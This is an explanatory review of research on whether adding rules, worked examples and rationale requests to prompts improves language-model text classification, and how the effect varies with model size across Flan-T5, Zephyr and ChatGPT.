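# Do rules, worked examples and rationales in prompts improve language-model classification, and does the effect depend on model size?

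## What a classification prompt can contain and how the answers are scored

Text classification means assigning a piece of text one label from a fixed list, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review, or "hateful" or "not hateful" for a post. The older way to build a classifier is to collect thousands of labelled texts and train a model on them. With a large language model, someone can instead write a prompt, a passage of ordinary language that names the task and includes the text to label, and the model generates the label as a continuation. A new task needs a new prompt but no change to the model's weights.

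A classification prompt can be a single line, or it can run to a page, with rules for awkward cases, a few worked examples and a request to explain before answering. Experiments have given conflicting results on whether these additions make the labels more accurate and whether the effect depends on model size, partly because researchers have put different things in the prompt and scored the output in different ways.

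### From prompt to label

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, based on all the text before it. A model trained only to do this can continue a text but doesn't reliably carry out requests. To fix this, developers use instruction tuning, which is further training on many tasks phrased as instructions and paired with correct answers. Google's Flan-T5 models, released in 2022, were tuned on 1,836 tasks, according to the catalogue *Transformer models* (2023). A model tuned this way can attempt a new task from its description alone.

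A language model writes free text, but a classifier has to return one label. An early solution was to compare the probabilities the model gives to "yes" and "no" and take the higher, without having the model write an answer. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021) pointed out that the many ways of saying yes split the probability among them, so the word "yes" can look less likely than it should. The paper instead added a list of the allowed labels to the prompt, under the heading OPTIONS, and let the model write its answer. A parser, a short program, then searches the answer for one of those labels and records it.

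### A sentiment prompt in four steps

*Functionality learning through specification instructions* (Luz de Araujo and Roth, 2023) uses prompts made of separable parts, which makes them a convenient example. Suppose the text to label is "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't."

The first part is the task description, such as "Is the sentiment of the following sentence positive, negative or neutral?" It gives the model only the task and the label names. The model has to rely on its training to decide what counts as neutral or how to label a sentence that expresses a disappointed expectation.

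A prompt can also contain rules, which Luz de Araujo and Roth call specification instructions. One of their rules applies to the plane sentence: "negation of previous negative statement should be neutral or positive." Another gives the speaker's own opinion priority over opinions the speaker reports. The full sentiment prompt has nearly forty rules. A rule can change which texts a label covers, or settle cases the task description left open. It is narrower than a definition, which describes what a label such as "hate speech" covers in general and leaves the particular cases to the model.

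The third part is a handful of exemplars, which are inputs shown with their labels. Luz de Araujo and Roth drew four at random from the training data for each prompt, two per label, and shuffled them. A typical one would be the review excerpt "a sweet and modest and ultimately winning story", followed by the options and the answer "positive". An exemplar shows the layout of a question and its answer, the set of labels, the sort of text to expect, and some evidence of which inputs go with which label. This makes a gain from exemplars hard to interpret. A model's score can go up when it switches from a chatty sentence to the single word "positive", even if it judges sentiment no better than before.

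Random exemplars may also miss the hard cases. These four come from review data that has no neutral label, so a model classifying the plane sentence is given no example of "neutral", one of its three permitted answers.

The last part is a request for a rationale, which tells the model to state which rules apply and why before giving the label. This request adds no information about the task. Each token the model generates depends on the text before it, so the reasons can change the label only if they come first. Luz de Araujo and Roth allowed 20 tokens for an ordinary answer and 150 more when they asked for a rationale.

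A request of this sort differs from supplying rationales, although both are commonly called "chain-of-thought prompting". To supply a rationale, a person writes the reasoning into an exemplar, for instance that "but it wasn't" cancels "awful", so the sentence isn't negative. This gives the model good reasoning to imitate and may also show where a label's boundary lies. With only a request, the model has no such example and may reason badly. Luz de Araujo and Roth only requested rationales, and where their exemplars needed one, they inserted the word "rationale" as a placeholder. Their experiment therefore can't show whether well-written supplied rationales would help.

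The parts also differ greatly in length. Averaged over all the tasks, a prompt with only the task description was about 75 tokens long. Adding exemplars brought it to 391 tokens, while adding rules instead brought it to 723. A prompt with all four parts was 1,163 tokens long.

### The texts

The usual dataset for sentiment is SST-2. It derives from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which according to Hugging Face contains 11,855 sentences from film reviews. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) labelled these sentences only as positive or negative in *GLUE*, a collection of nine language tasks. They kept the test labels private, so many experimenters use the public validation set instead. It has 872 sentences, so one percentage point of accuracy is about nine sentences.

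Quora Question Pairs (QQP) is a paraphrase task built from the question-and-answer site Quora. The model has to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. New's *Learning to Understand What People Ask on the Internet* gives an example of a matching pair: "Should I learn Python or Java first?" and a longer question about choosing between Java and Python. Wang and colleagues report that 63% of the pairs are non-duplicates.

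Hate speech is harder to label because people must first decide what counts as hate speech. In *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017) found 33,458 Twitter users who had used terms from a list that internet users had identified as hateful. They sampled about 25,000 of those users' tweets that contained a listed term. At least three paid online workers then labeled each tweet as hate speech, offensive but not hateful, or neither. The majority vote put 5% of the tweets in the first category and 76% in the second.

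Founta, Djouvas and colleagues (2018), in *Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior*, worried that choosing tweets by keyword biases the data. They drew seven-eighths of their 80,000 tweets from a random sample and picked the rest for having strongly negative sentiment and at least one offensive word. Five workers labelled each tweet as abusive, hateful, spam or normal, and 7.5% of their judgments were "hateful".

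The two teams also gave their workers different definitions of hate speech. Davidson and colleagues defined it as language that expresses hatred towards a targeted group, or is meant to demean or insult its members. Founta and colleagues included targeted individuals, and added that the attack must be based on attributes such as race, religion or gender. Davidson and colleagues also noticed that their workers tended to label racist and homophobic slurs as hateful but sexist ones as only offensive. A sensible rule in a prompt can therefore produce answers that don't match these labels.

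### Test suites

A sample of ordinary text contains few examples of any one difficulty, so a model can get a high score even if it fails at negation, for example. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method adapted from software testing. People list the abilities a task requires and then write many small cases for each one, often from templates with slots for the verb or the noun. Some cases have a known right answer. Others test how the model's answer changes when the text is edited. Changing a person's name shouldn't change the predicted sentiment, and adding "You are lame" to a tweet shouldn't make the prediction more positive.

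The plane sentence comes from their sentiment suite, where the accepted answers are positive or neutral. A model that labels it negative because of the word "awful" gets it wrong. One classifier that labeled 92.7% of SST-2 correctly failed 84.8% of cases of this type.

Their suite for Quora questions includes a pair that differ only in their pronouns but are not duplicates. One is whether, if Joshua and Chloe were alone, "he would reject her", and the other is whether "she would reject him".

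Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) did the same for hate speech in *HateCheck*, after interviewing 21 staff at 16 organisations that deal with online hate. Several interviewees complained that moderation systems flag counterspeech, in which someone quotes or describes hate to oppose it. So HateCheck includes sentences like "You have to stop calling [IDENTITY] disgusting", where a group's name replaces [IDENTITY]. The right label is non-hateful, even though an insult appears next to the group's name. HateCheck has 3,728 cases covering 29 "functionalities", the separate abilities being tested. Eighteen involve hateful text and eleven involve harmless text that resembles it.

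Each functionality has a pass rate, the share of its cases that the model labels correctly. Luz de Araujo and Roth average these rates to score the whole suite, so the 30 cases on innocent words that look like slurs count as much as the 173 on quoted hate. Röttger and colleagues stress that passing a test shows only that the model lacks one particular weakness, and they recommend using suites to supplement real posts, not replace them.

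A test suite can also be used as training data. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2022) did this in *Checking HateCheck*, and their classifier improved on some functionalities they had held out of training but got worse on ordinary hate speech data. Rules in a prompt are an attempt to give a model the same knowledge without retraining it.

### Accuracy, F1 and macro-F1

When Röttger and colleagues merged every label other than "hateful" into one, hateful tweets made up 5.8% of the Davidson data and 5.0% of the Founta data. In HateCheck the share is 68.8%. The mix of classes affects every common score, and a small invented example shows how. Take 1,000 tweets, 50 of them hateful, and a model that flags 60:

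| | Actually hateful | Actually not hateful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's label: hateful | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Model's label: not hateful | 20 | 920 | 940 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is the share of all labels that are right, here (30 + 920) / 1,000, or 95%. Even a model that never flags anything would be right 95% of the time.

Precision and recall are calculated for one class, here hateful tweets. Precision is the share of flagged tweets that are hateful (30 of 60, or 0.50). Recall is the share of hateful tweets that the model flagged (30 of 50, or 0.60). The F1 score is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either one is low. The F1 score here is about 0.55, while the model that never flags anything gets 0.

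Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores of all the classes, so rare classes count as much as common ones. The non-hateful class has an F1 of 0.97 in this example, so macro-F1 is 0.76, compared with 0.49 for the model that flags nothing. An average weighted towards the common classes can hide poor performance on rare ones. Davidson and colleagues reported an overall F1 of 0.90 for their classifier, but its precision on hate speech was 0.44 and its recall was 0.61.

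The name "macro-F1" is also ambiguous. Some researchers average precision and recall over the classes and then take the harmonic mean, instead of averaging the per-class F1 scores. The two methods agree to two decimals in the table above, but Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, showed that they can differ by up to 0.5 and can rank classifiers differently.

F1 also depends on how common each class is, as Opitz (2024) works out in general form in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*. If the same invented model still catches 60% of hateful tweets and wrongly flags about 3% of the others, but is tested on 500 tweets of each kind, its F1 on the hateful class rises from 0.55 to 0.74, while its accuracy falls from 95% to 78%. Scores from two datasets with different class mixes are therefore a poor guide to which prompt is better. It is safer to compare two prompts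 on the same texts.

### Size and capability

A model's size is its number of parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts and that together determine the model's output. Flan-T5 comes in five sizes: 80 million, 250 million, 780 million, 3 billion and 11 billion parameters. Capability is how well a model performs tasks. Larger models are usually more capable, but better data, longer training and better tuning can also add a lot of capability without changing a model's size.

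Luz de Araujo and Roth note that the five Flan-T5 models share their architecture, training data and training procedure and differ only in parameter count, which makes them useful for studying the effect of size. Even so, the 3-billion-parameter model did better than the 11-billion one on the plain sentiment prompt. Comparisons across model families are much weaker evidence about size. The same experiment included Zephyr, a chat model with 7 billion parameters, and an early-2023 version of ChatGPT whose size OpenAI has not disclosed. Both had been tuned on human or machine preferences, while Flan-T5 had not. If rules help ChatGPT but not the smallest Flan-T5, the cause could be the number of parameters or the tuning.

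## A controlled comparison of prompt parts in models from 80 million parameters upward

Luz de Araujo and Roth provide the most direct evidence on model size because they gave every model the same prompts and added one part at a time. They published the final version in November 2024 in the proceedings of EMNLP, a conference on language processing. They conclude that rules hurt small models and help models from about 3 billion parameters upward, but the scores behind the averages support a weaker version of that claim.

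### The prompts, the rules and the models

Every prompt contains the task description. One baseline uses only this description, and the other adds four exemplars. The remaining four prompts add the rules, with or without exemplars and with or without a request for a rationale. Only prompts with rules request a rationale, because the rationale must state which rules apply. The experiment therefore can't show the effect of asking a model to explain its answer without giving it rules.

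There are 144 rules, one for each functionality in four test suites: 38 for sentiment, 53 for paraphrase, 29 for hate speech and 24 for reading comprehension, where the model copies the answer to a question from a Wikipedia passage. One of the two researchers wrote the rules after inspecting the test cases, and adapted the hate-speech rules from descriptions by Röttger and colleagues. The rules average ten words. A typical paraphrase rule is that "before" and "after" have different meanings, and one of the hate-speech rules is that reclaimed slurs are not hateful. The full prompt contains all the rules for its task, so a hate-speech prompt for a one-line tweet includes 29 rules, most of them irrelevant to that tweet.

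The seven models tested were the five sizes of Flan-T5, Zephyr, and ChatGPT (version gpt-3.5-turbo-0301). Flan-T5 and Zephyr ran on the researchers' own server, and ChatGPT ran through OpenAI's interface. All of them used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token instead of drawing one at random.

Luz de Araujo and Roth report a single run and test each difference for significance. They randomly swap outputs between two prompts 10,000 times and count how often the resulting gap is as large as the real one. This tests whether a difference could come from the particular texts in the sample, but not whether another wording of the rules would have given the same result. The researchers list wording, prompt format and the choice of rules among the factors they did not vary systematically.

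### The score G

Each task has an ordinary dataset and a test suite, and a rule can easily help on one and hurt on the other. The experiment combines the two in a score called G. It comes from earlier work on retraining models with test cases, which Luz de Araujo and Roth (2023) described in *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning*. G is the harmonic mean of the two scores:

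G = 2 × dataset score × suite score / (dataset score + suite score)

The dataset score is accuracy for sentiment and paraphrase, the F1 of the hateful class for the two Twitter datasets, and the share of exactly matching answers for reading comprehension. The suite score is the average pass rate over all functionalities.

G can rise even when a model becomes less accurate on ordinary text. Suppose a model labels 90% of film reviews correctly and has an average pass rate of 60% on the sentiment suite. Its G is 2 × 90 × 60 / 150, or 72, a little below the ordinary average of 75. If rules raise the suite score to 70% and lower accuracy on the reviews to 85%, G rises to 76.8.

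Like F1, G is low if either of its parts is low. In the earlier retraining work, one reading model matched only 3.82% of the ordinary answers after training on test cases, and its G was 7.33. These figures imply a suite score of around 90, so an ordinary average would have been much higher than G, at about 47.

This matters most for hate speech, where most models get a low G, between 20 and 30, on the Davidson data with the plain prompt. A classifier that flagged everything would have an F1 of about 11, because only about 5.8% of the Davidson tweets are hateful. It would pass the 18 hateful functionalities in HateCheck and fail the other 11, for a suite score of 62. Its G would be about 19. The four larger Flan-T5 models do barely better with the plain prompt, scoring between 20.7 and 22.3. The 80-million-parameter model scores 0.00 on both hate-speech datasets with every prompt, most likely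 because it never correctly flags a hateful tweet.

### The average effect of rules

Adding rules to the plain task description lowers the average G across all tasks in the three smaller Flan-T5 models and raises it in the other four models. The same happens when both prompts also contain exemplars. The average effect changes from negative to positive somewhere between 780 million and 3 billion parameters.

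But the average includes reading comprehension, which isn't a classification task. The table below shows the reported change alongside one recalculated from the published scores for only the sentiment, paraphrase and two hate-speech datasets. The recalculation uses only prompts with the complete set of rules. The published average also covers runs in which the researchers withheld some rules, but this makes little difference to the totals.

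| Change in G when rules are added | All tasks, no exemplars | Classification only, no exemplars | All tasks, with exemplars | Classification only, with exemplars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 80M | −1.24 | −0.85 | −0.11 | −0.20 |
| Flan-T5 250M | −1.83 | −1.55 | −1.60 | −1.82 |
| Flan-T5 780M | −0.58 | −0.77 | −0.70 | −0.85 |
| Flan-T5 3B | +0.19 | −0.24 | +1.17 | +1.46 |
| Flan-T5 11B | +1.71 | +2.63 | +1.34 | +2.27 |
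| Zephyr 7B | +3.06 | +2.25 | +1.62 | +2.01 |
| ChatGPT | +1.22 | +0.70 | +1.29 | +1.29 |

Excluding reading comprehension changes the result only for the 3-billion-parameter model. Without exemplars, its reported gain of 0.19 becomes a loss of 0.24. The reported gain was already doubtful, since its p-value in the researchers' own test was 0.19, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five. With exemplars, the model gains 1.46 points on the classification tasks, but all of that comes from one dataset, Founta, where G rises by 6.0 with a p-value of 0.13. The evidence that the 3-billion-parameter model benefits on classification is therefore weak, and the smallest Flan-T5 model with a clear average gain has 11 billion parameters.

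Hate speech also counts twice in these averages because it has two datasets. On sentiment and paraphrase alone, adding rules to the plain prompt lowers the average in all seven models, by about 1.5 points in ChatGPT and up to about 3 in the largest Flan-T5. When both prompts include exemplars, adding rules raises the average only in ChatGPT, by less than half a point. So the positive averages in the larger models depend on hate speech and reading comprehension.

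Separating the scores for datasets and suites gives another reason not to treat 3 billion parameters as the size at which models begin to use rules. Luz de Araujo and Roth found that rules raised average performance on the suites from 250 million parameters upward, but on ordinary datasets only from 3 billion. They had expected the suites to benefit more, since every suite case has a rule written for it and an ordinary review or tweet often has none. The 250- and 780-million-parameter models therefore benefited from rules on the suites, but their scores on ordinary text fell enough to lower their overall average.

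The change of sign also depends on who writes the rules. For a separate set of prompts, Luz de Araujo and Roth had ChatGPT write a rule for each functionality from its name and up to six test cases. These rules were much longer, at 37 words on average, and often too specific. Under one rule, two questions mean the same thing if they differ only by an adjective that doesn't change the basic meaning of a job title. But the correct answer in the suite is that "Is Susan a lawyer?" and "Is Susan a good lawyer?" are different questions.

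With exemplars in both prompts, the machine-written rules lowered the 3-billion-parameter model's all-task average by 1.8 points, whereas the handwritten rules had raised it by 1.2. Most of the loss came from reading comprehension. The 11-billion-parameter model still gained 0.8 points from the machine-written rules, and ChatGPT gained 1.6 from its own rules, slightly more than from the handwritten ones. On this average, handwritten rules started to help at 3 billion parameters, but machine-written rules only at 11 billion.

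### Sentiment, paraphrase and hate speech

The averages combine tasks with very different results. The next table compares the plain task description with the same description plus rules, with no exemplars in either prompt.

| Change in G when rules are added | Sentiment | Paraphrase | Hate speech (Davidson) | Hate speech (Founta) | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 80M | 0.0 | −3.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −3.1 |
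| Flan-T5 250M | +1.3 | −4.5 | −2.1 | −0.9 | −2.6 |
| Flan-T5 780M | +3.8 | −9.7 | +0.4 | +2.4 | +0.3 |
| Flan-T5 3B | −0.9 | −3.6 | +0.8 | +2.7 | +2.0 |
| Flan-T5 11B | +2.0 | −8.1 | +5.6 | +11.1 | −1.0 |
| Zephyr 7B | −2.1 | −2.0 | +2.6 | +10.5 | +7.2 |
| ChatGPT | −3.7 | +0.7 | +1.2 | +4.6 | +4.9 |

In sentiment classification, the effect of rules shows no steady trend with model size. Rules help at 250 million and 780 million parameters, although they hurt on average across all tasks at those sizes. At 3 billion, they slightly reduce performance, but the loss is just short of significance. They help again at 11 billion and hurt ChatGPT the most.

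The scores with the task description alone may explain part of this. The 3-billion-parameter model already has a G of 90.8 and ChatGPT has 93.1, so neither has much room to improve. The 11-billion model starts at 82.1 and reaches 84.1 with rules, still well below the 3-billion model's score without them. But limited room to improve can't explain why ChatGPT's score fell to 89.4.

Rules do the clearest harm on paraphrase, where they lower G at every Flan-T5 size. The harm doesn't fade as the models grow, and the two largest losses are at 780 million and 11 billion parameters. When both prompts contain exemplars, the loss shrinks from 9.7 points to 4.1 at 780 million and from 8.1 to 2.4 at 11 billion. ChatGPT is the only one of the seven models that gains from rules on paraphrase, by 0.7 points without exemplars and 2.8 with them.

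Two features of Flan-T5 make it hard to tell whether the paraphrase rules are bad rules. One is its limited capacity for long prompts. *A Comparative Study of Task Adaptation Techniques of Large Language Models* (2025) gives Flan-T5's context capacity as 512 tokens, while prompts with rules averaged 723 across the tasks, and the paraphrase list is the longest of the four. Luz de Araujo and Roth checked whether length explained their results by correlating the length of each prompt with the share of models that answered it correctly. The overall correlation was close to zero (−0.02), but that share pools all seven models, so the check could miss a problem confined to one family.

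Flan-T5's training also complicates the comparison. *A Comparative Study of Task Adaptation Techniques* notes that the model's tuning included tasks from GLUE, the collection that supplied both the film reviews and the Quora questions for this experiment. Flan-T5 therefore probably saw something close to the one-line question about whether two questions match, but not a page of 53 rules followed by that question. This makes the plain prompt an unusually strong baseline for these models, and rules might compare better with it on an unfamiliar task.

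Rules help most with hate speech, and within the Flan-T5 family the gains grow with model size. On the Founta data, rules make no difference at 80 million parameters and cause a small loss at 250 million. They produce gains of 2.4 and 2.7 points at the next two sizes and 11.1 points at 11 billion, where G rises from 36.8 to 47.9. Zephyr gains almost as much. The pattern on the Davidson data is similar, but the gains are smaller, with 5.6 points at 11 billion.

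These gains probably extend beyond the artificial test cases to the tweets. A hypothetical model with an F1 of 14 on the tweets and a suite score of 60 would have a G of 22.7, close to the plain score of the 11-billion model on Davidson. Even a perfect suite score would raise its G only to 24.6. The real model reached 27.9 with rules, so it almost certainly labelled the tweets better as well, though it is still a poor hate speech detector for practical use.

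No combination of model and rule prompt beat its baseline on every task. ChatGPT came closest, improving on paraphrase, reading and both hate-speech datasets. The best sentiment score came from ChatGPT and the best paraphrase score from the 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5, both with only the plain task description, so adding to the prompt did not help the best model for either task.

### The effect of exemplars

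Exemplars help more reliably than rules. Adding them to the plain task description raises the all-task average in every model except the smallest, which loses 0.27 points. The gains are between 0.5 and 0.7 points in the middle three Flan-T5 models, 3.3 in the 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5, 3.9 in Zephyr and 10.7 in ChatGPT.

The figure for ChatGPT is misleading as evidence about classification because its reading score jumps from 14.4 to 64.2 with exemplars. An answer on the reading task counts as correct only if it matches the expected string exactly, so a full sentence containing the right name scores nothing. The most likely explanation for the jump is that the exemplars taught ChatGPT to reply with just the name. The same recalculation as before, using only the classification tasks, puts its gain at about 1.0 point. Zephyr and the 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5 still gain 4.0 and 3.7 points.

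Sentiment is again the exception. Exemplars lower its score by an average of 0.67 points across the seven models, though results vary widely, with the 11-billion-parameter model gaining 4.8 points and Zephyr losing 6.2. This is possibly because the sentiment exemplars never include the label "neutral", which could make a model less likely to choose it, but the experiment didn't test this.

The gains from exemplars and rules also partly overlap. On the Founta data, the 11-billion-parameter model gains 7.5 points from exemplars alone, 11.1 from rules alone and 14.3 from both together, which is less than the sum of the separate gains. The combination is still that model's best prompt, and its all-task average of 66.2 is the highest of any model and prompt in the study. Across the study, rules with exemplars nearly always did better than rules without them.

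### The effect of asking for a rationale

Adding a request for a rationale to the prompt usually lowered a model's average score across all tasks. Without exemplars, the average fell in all seven models. With exemplars, it fell in five and rose by less than a point in two, the 250- and 780-million-parameter versions of Flan-T5.

Some of the losses are very large, but only Zephyr and ChatGPT produced rationales. The largest Flan-T5 either ignored the request or copied out the list of rules, and the smaller ones ignored it altogether. The Flan-T5 scores therefore measure the effect of adding a sentence to the prompt and are not evidence about the effect of reasoning.

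Most of the drop in the bigger Flan-T5 models' scores is in reading comprehension. When the prompt has rules but no exemplars, the request cuts the 11-billion model's reading score from 81.1 to 11.3 and its all-task average by 14.3 points. Its average on the classification tasks falls by only 0.4 points.

The losses in the two chat models are more informative because these models did write out reasons, and their labels got worse. Without exemplars, ChatGPT's classification average drops by 8.5 points, with its sentiment score falling from 89.4 to 78.0 and its paraphrase score from 75.5 to 65.8. Zephyr loses 5.6 points without exemplars and 25.9 with them, and its sentiment score falls from 78.2 to 48.1.

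Part of this is an artefact of the set-up, because ChatGPT sometimes hit the token limit before it reached a label. This happened in as many as 17% of its sentiment answers when the prompt had every part. When Luz de Araujo and Roth rescored only the completed answers, the scores improved but stayed below those of the prompts without the request, so the token limit doesn't fully explain the result. They also read a sample of ChatGPT's explanations and found that it often applied rules that didn't fit the text.

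The model in this experiment has the unusual task of searching a list of up to 53 rules, picking the relevant ones and justifying the choice, all in about a hundred words. A poor result is therefore weak evidence against letting a model think through an ordinary classification question.

### What a ladder of sizes can show

The five Flan-T5 models differ only in their number of parameters. On the Founta data, rules lower the 250-million-parameter model's score by 0.9 points and raise the 11-billion-parameter model's by 11.1, so something that changes with size must be responsible for the difference.

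A comparison of unrelated models can't support that step. With the plain prompt, Zephyr averages 43.2 across all tasks, while the two largest Flan-T5 models average 63.6 and 61.6. Almost all of the gap comes from paraphrase and reading comprehension. Zephyr has 7 billion parameters, which puts it between those two models in size, so its scores should fall between theirs if only size mattered. The prompts may also favour Flan-T5, since their OPTIONS list comes from the tuning of Flan-T5's predecessors.

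The comparison covers five model sizes, with a wide gap between 780 million and 3 billion parameters, so it can't locate a turning point precisely. It also can't separate the effect of size from the effect of capability.

The 11-billion model's results are also odd, because with the plain prompt it does worse than the 3-billion model on sentiment, paraphrase and reading. This doesn't seem to be peculiar to these prompts. *Evaluating the Robustness to Instructions of Large Language Models* (2023) tested the same five models on four other datasets, covering question answering and relation extraction (working out how two things named in a text are related). Performance rose with size up to 780 million parameters and was then uneven at 3 and 11 billion. On the hardest dataset it peaked at 3 billion. Some of the gain that rules appear to give the 11-billion model might just make up for its drop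 with the plain prompt. This looks likely on sentiment, but on Founta the 11-billion model already did better than the 3-billion one without rules.

These results are dated, because far more capable models have replaced both Flan-T5 and this version of ChatGPT. The crossover near 3 billion parameters comes from one model family, trained in one way and given one list of rules. Better training has since made small models much stronger, so there is little reason to expect a current 3-billion-parameter model to respond to rules as Flan-T5 did.

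Later work gives some support to the broader idea that a model needs a certain level of ability before explicit instructions help it. Luz de Araujo's doctoral dissertation, *Specification overfitting in NLP systems* (2025), describes experiments in which the prompt assigns the model a persona, such as an expert in some field. Irrelevant details about the persona, such as a name or a favourite colour, often lowered performance on the task, even in the largest models tested. He and his colleagues then added instructions spelling out how a persona should and shouldn't affect the answers. Again, only the largest models benefited, becoming more robust to the irrelevant details. Luz de Araujo expects that such instructions may work for a wider range of models as models improve.

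## How rules misfire and affect one another: evidence from withheld rules and model explanations

Rules mostly raised average scores on hate speech and mostly lowered them on paraphrase, but these averages do not show how the models used the rules. To study this, Luz de Araujo and Roth removed rules from the prompt, checked which cases the models then handled worse, and read the explanations that ChatGPT and Zephyr gave for their labels.

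### Taking the matching rule out of the prompt

No list of rules covers every case. Under the sentiment rules, for instance, the model should ignore people's names and locations, but no rule covers the names of organisations. To estimate how a list affects cases it leaves out, Luz de Araujo and Roth ran the test suites under three conditions. The prompt contained all the rules, all except the one written for the case being tested, or all except that rule's whole class, such as every rule about negation. Ordinary reviews and tweets have no matching rule to remove, so only the suite half of G can differ between conditions.

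For each functionality, Luz de Araujo and Roth calculated how much the pass rate changed relative to prompts without rules, averaging over models and prompts, and ranked the functionalities by this change. The rankings were almost the same in all three conditions. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.89 between the full list and the list without the matching rule, meaning that about 19 in 20 pairs of functionalities came in the same order. It was 0.85 between the full list and the list without the whole class. They concluded that the set of rules as a whole matters more than even the most relevant rule.

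The evidence for this is weaker than the two figures suggest. All three rankings subtract the same baseline pass rates, which raises the correlations. The lists also contain duplicates. In the published paraphrase list, 21 of the 53 rules repeat another rule word for word, so removing one often leaves an identical copy in the prompt. This happened with a pair of questions about what an assistant "should worry about" and "should not worry about". After the matching rule was removed, ChatGPT cited its copy elsewhere in the list and answered correctly.

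The averages also include small models that may not have been using the rules at all. The published scores make it possible to look at each model separately:

| Change in G when the matching rule is withheld | Sentiment, no exemplars | Sentiment, with exemplars | Paraphrase, no exemplars | Paraphrase, with exemplars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 80M | −0.13 | −0.02 | −0.49 | −0.07 |
| Flan-T5 250M | +0.37 | +0.04 | +0.02 | 0.00 |
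| Flan-T5 780M | +0.07 | −0.15 | −0.19 | +0.01 |
| Flan-T5 3B | +0.06 | −0.09 | −0.02 | −0.13 |
| Flan-T5 11B | −1.14 | −1.32 | −0.35 | −0.03 |
| Zephyr 7B | −1.46 | −0.97 | −0.55 | +0.01 |
| ChatGPT | −2.35 | −1.41 | −1.47 | −2.12 |

On sentiment, where duplicates are rare, withholding the matching rule makes almost no difference for models with up to 3 billion parameters. It lowers the scores of the 11-billion model, Zephyr and ChatGPT, the three models with the clearest average gains from rules. ChatGPT's drop of 2.35 points in G corresponds to a fall of roughly four or five points in the average pass rate on the suite. These differences are small, and Luz de Araujo and Roth tested each condition only against the baseline, not against the other conditions. But they suggest that the more capable models were responding to individual rules, while the smaller ones were mostly responding to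 the presence of a long list.

Hate speech can't be checked in this way, because G there barely responds to changes in the suite score.

Removing more rules didn't always lower the score further. With exemplars in the prompt, ChatGPT scored 89.4 on sentiment with the full list of rules, 87.9 without the matching rule, and 90.3 without that rule's whole class. Some rules must therefore have lowered the score on cases that neighbouring rules were meant to help.

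### How this compares with fine-tuning

One reason to put rules in a prompt is that the alternative, training a model on test cases, can teach it to pass those tests without learning the task. In a 2022 experiment, Luz de Araujo and Roth trained BERT, an older language model, on the Davidson or Founta tweets and then on half of HateCheck. They repeated the HateCheck training many times, each time leaving out one functionality, one targeted group or one class of functionalities.

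In Luz de Araujo's thesis, the trained models scored over 99% accuracy on the suite when training covered every functionality. On cases left out of training, accuracy rose by about 25 points for targeted groups and about 10 points for functionalities, but didn't change significantly for classes. Macro-F1 on ordinary tweets fell from 69.7% to 63.5% on the Davidson dataset and from 71.7% to 66.2% on the Founta dataset.

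For example, one tweet asked for a scholarship in text with spaces between the letters. Training on HateCheck lowered the probability the model gave to the correct label, "not hateful", from 98% to 1%. In HateCheck, text with spaces between the letters is always hateful, because those cases test whether a model can detect disguised hate. The model seems to have learned to treat the spacing itself as a sign of hate. The equivalent rule in a prompt applies only to "hateful language" disguised with spaces, so a model that understands the rule should not make this mistake.

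Luz de Araujo and Roth concluded that overfitting is less of a concern with prompts than with fine-tuning, since the gaps between covered and withheld cases were much smaller. But the gains were much smaller too. In their 2023 work on fine-tuning, training on suite cases raised G on paraphrase from 74.7 to 93.3, but only to 80.1 for functionalities left out of training, so about 70% of the gain disappeared. Putting rules in a prompt with exemplars raised ChatGPT's paraphrase score from 77.3 to 80.1, but only to 78.0 without the matching rule, so about 75% of the gain disappeared. The prompting result covers one model on one task, chosen because no other model gained from the paraphrase rules, but it suggests that prompts may seem less prone to overfitting partly because they improve performance less.

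Fine-tuning reduced accuracy on ordinary text more, at least in its simplest form. Training on the sentiment suite lowered accuracy on film reviews from 91.7% to 82.3%, but mixing ordinary reviews into the training data kept it at 91.3%.

In his thesis, Luz de Araujo calls the general problem "specification overfitting", where a system improves on specified requirements but gets worse at others or at the broader task. He finds prompting less prone to it than fine-tuning. By his definition, though, the 250- and 780-million-parameter Flan-T5 models overfit to the rules in their prompts, because they improved on the suites but got worse on ordinary data.

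His later experiments are about personas and don't repeat the withheld-rule test on newer models, but they showed a related trade-off in conversations of more than 100 rounds. Models with an assigned persona at first followed instructions less well than the same models without one, then caught up as they drifted out of character.

### Three cases

Adding rules reduced performance most on the paraphrase cases about pronouns. In one case, the two questions differ in whether, if Antonio and Tara were alone, "he would reject her" or "she would reject him". Given only the task description, ChatGPT correctly treated these as different questions. When it was also given rules and exemplars and asked for a rationale, it concluded that the questions match. It cited the rule that the order of the questions is irrelevant, which means only that swapping the first and second question shouldn't change the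 answer, and then claimed that the gender of the pronouns is irrelevant too.

The list contained a rule for this case, that "he" and "she" have different meanings, but ChatGPT didn't use it. Across all models and prompts, the pass rate on these cases was 37 points lower with rules than without.

A rule can be useful mainly because of the other rules in the prompt. The sentiment list has separate rules for single positive, single negative and single neutral words. When the researchers removed the rule for positive words, ChatGPT applied the one for neutral words and labelled "perfect" neutral. When the positive rule was included, it answered correctly. On average, this rule raised the pass rate on such cases by 10 points. But ChatGPT hardly needs a rule to recognise "perfect" as positive, and at least in this example, the positive rule helped by keeping it from misapplying the neutral one.

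The third case is "Do I think this is an Indian airline? Yes", which is neutral. One rule in the list is that answering "yes" affirms the sentiment of the question, and another is that answering "yes" to a neutral question is neutral. With both rules in the prompt, ChatGPT cited the first, more general one and answered "positive", even though the question has no sentiment to affirm. Without any of the rules in this class, it answered "neutral".

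Compared with removing the whole class, the full list lowered the pass rate on these cases by 9.8 points, and the list without the matching rule lowered it by 16.9. Adding the matching rule therefore recovered about 7 of the roughly 17 points lost to the other rules.

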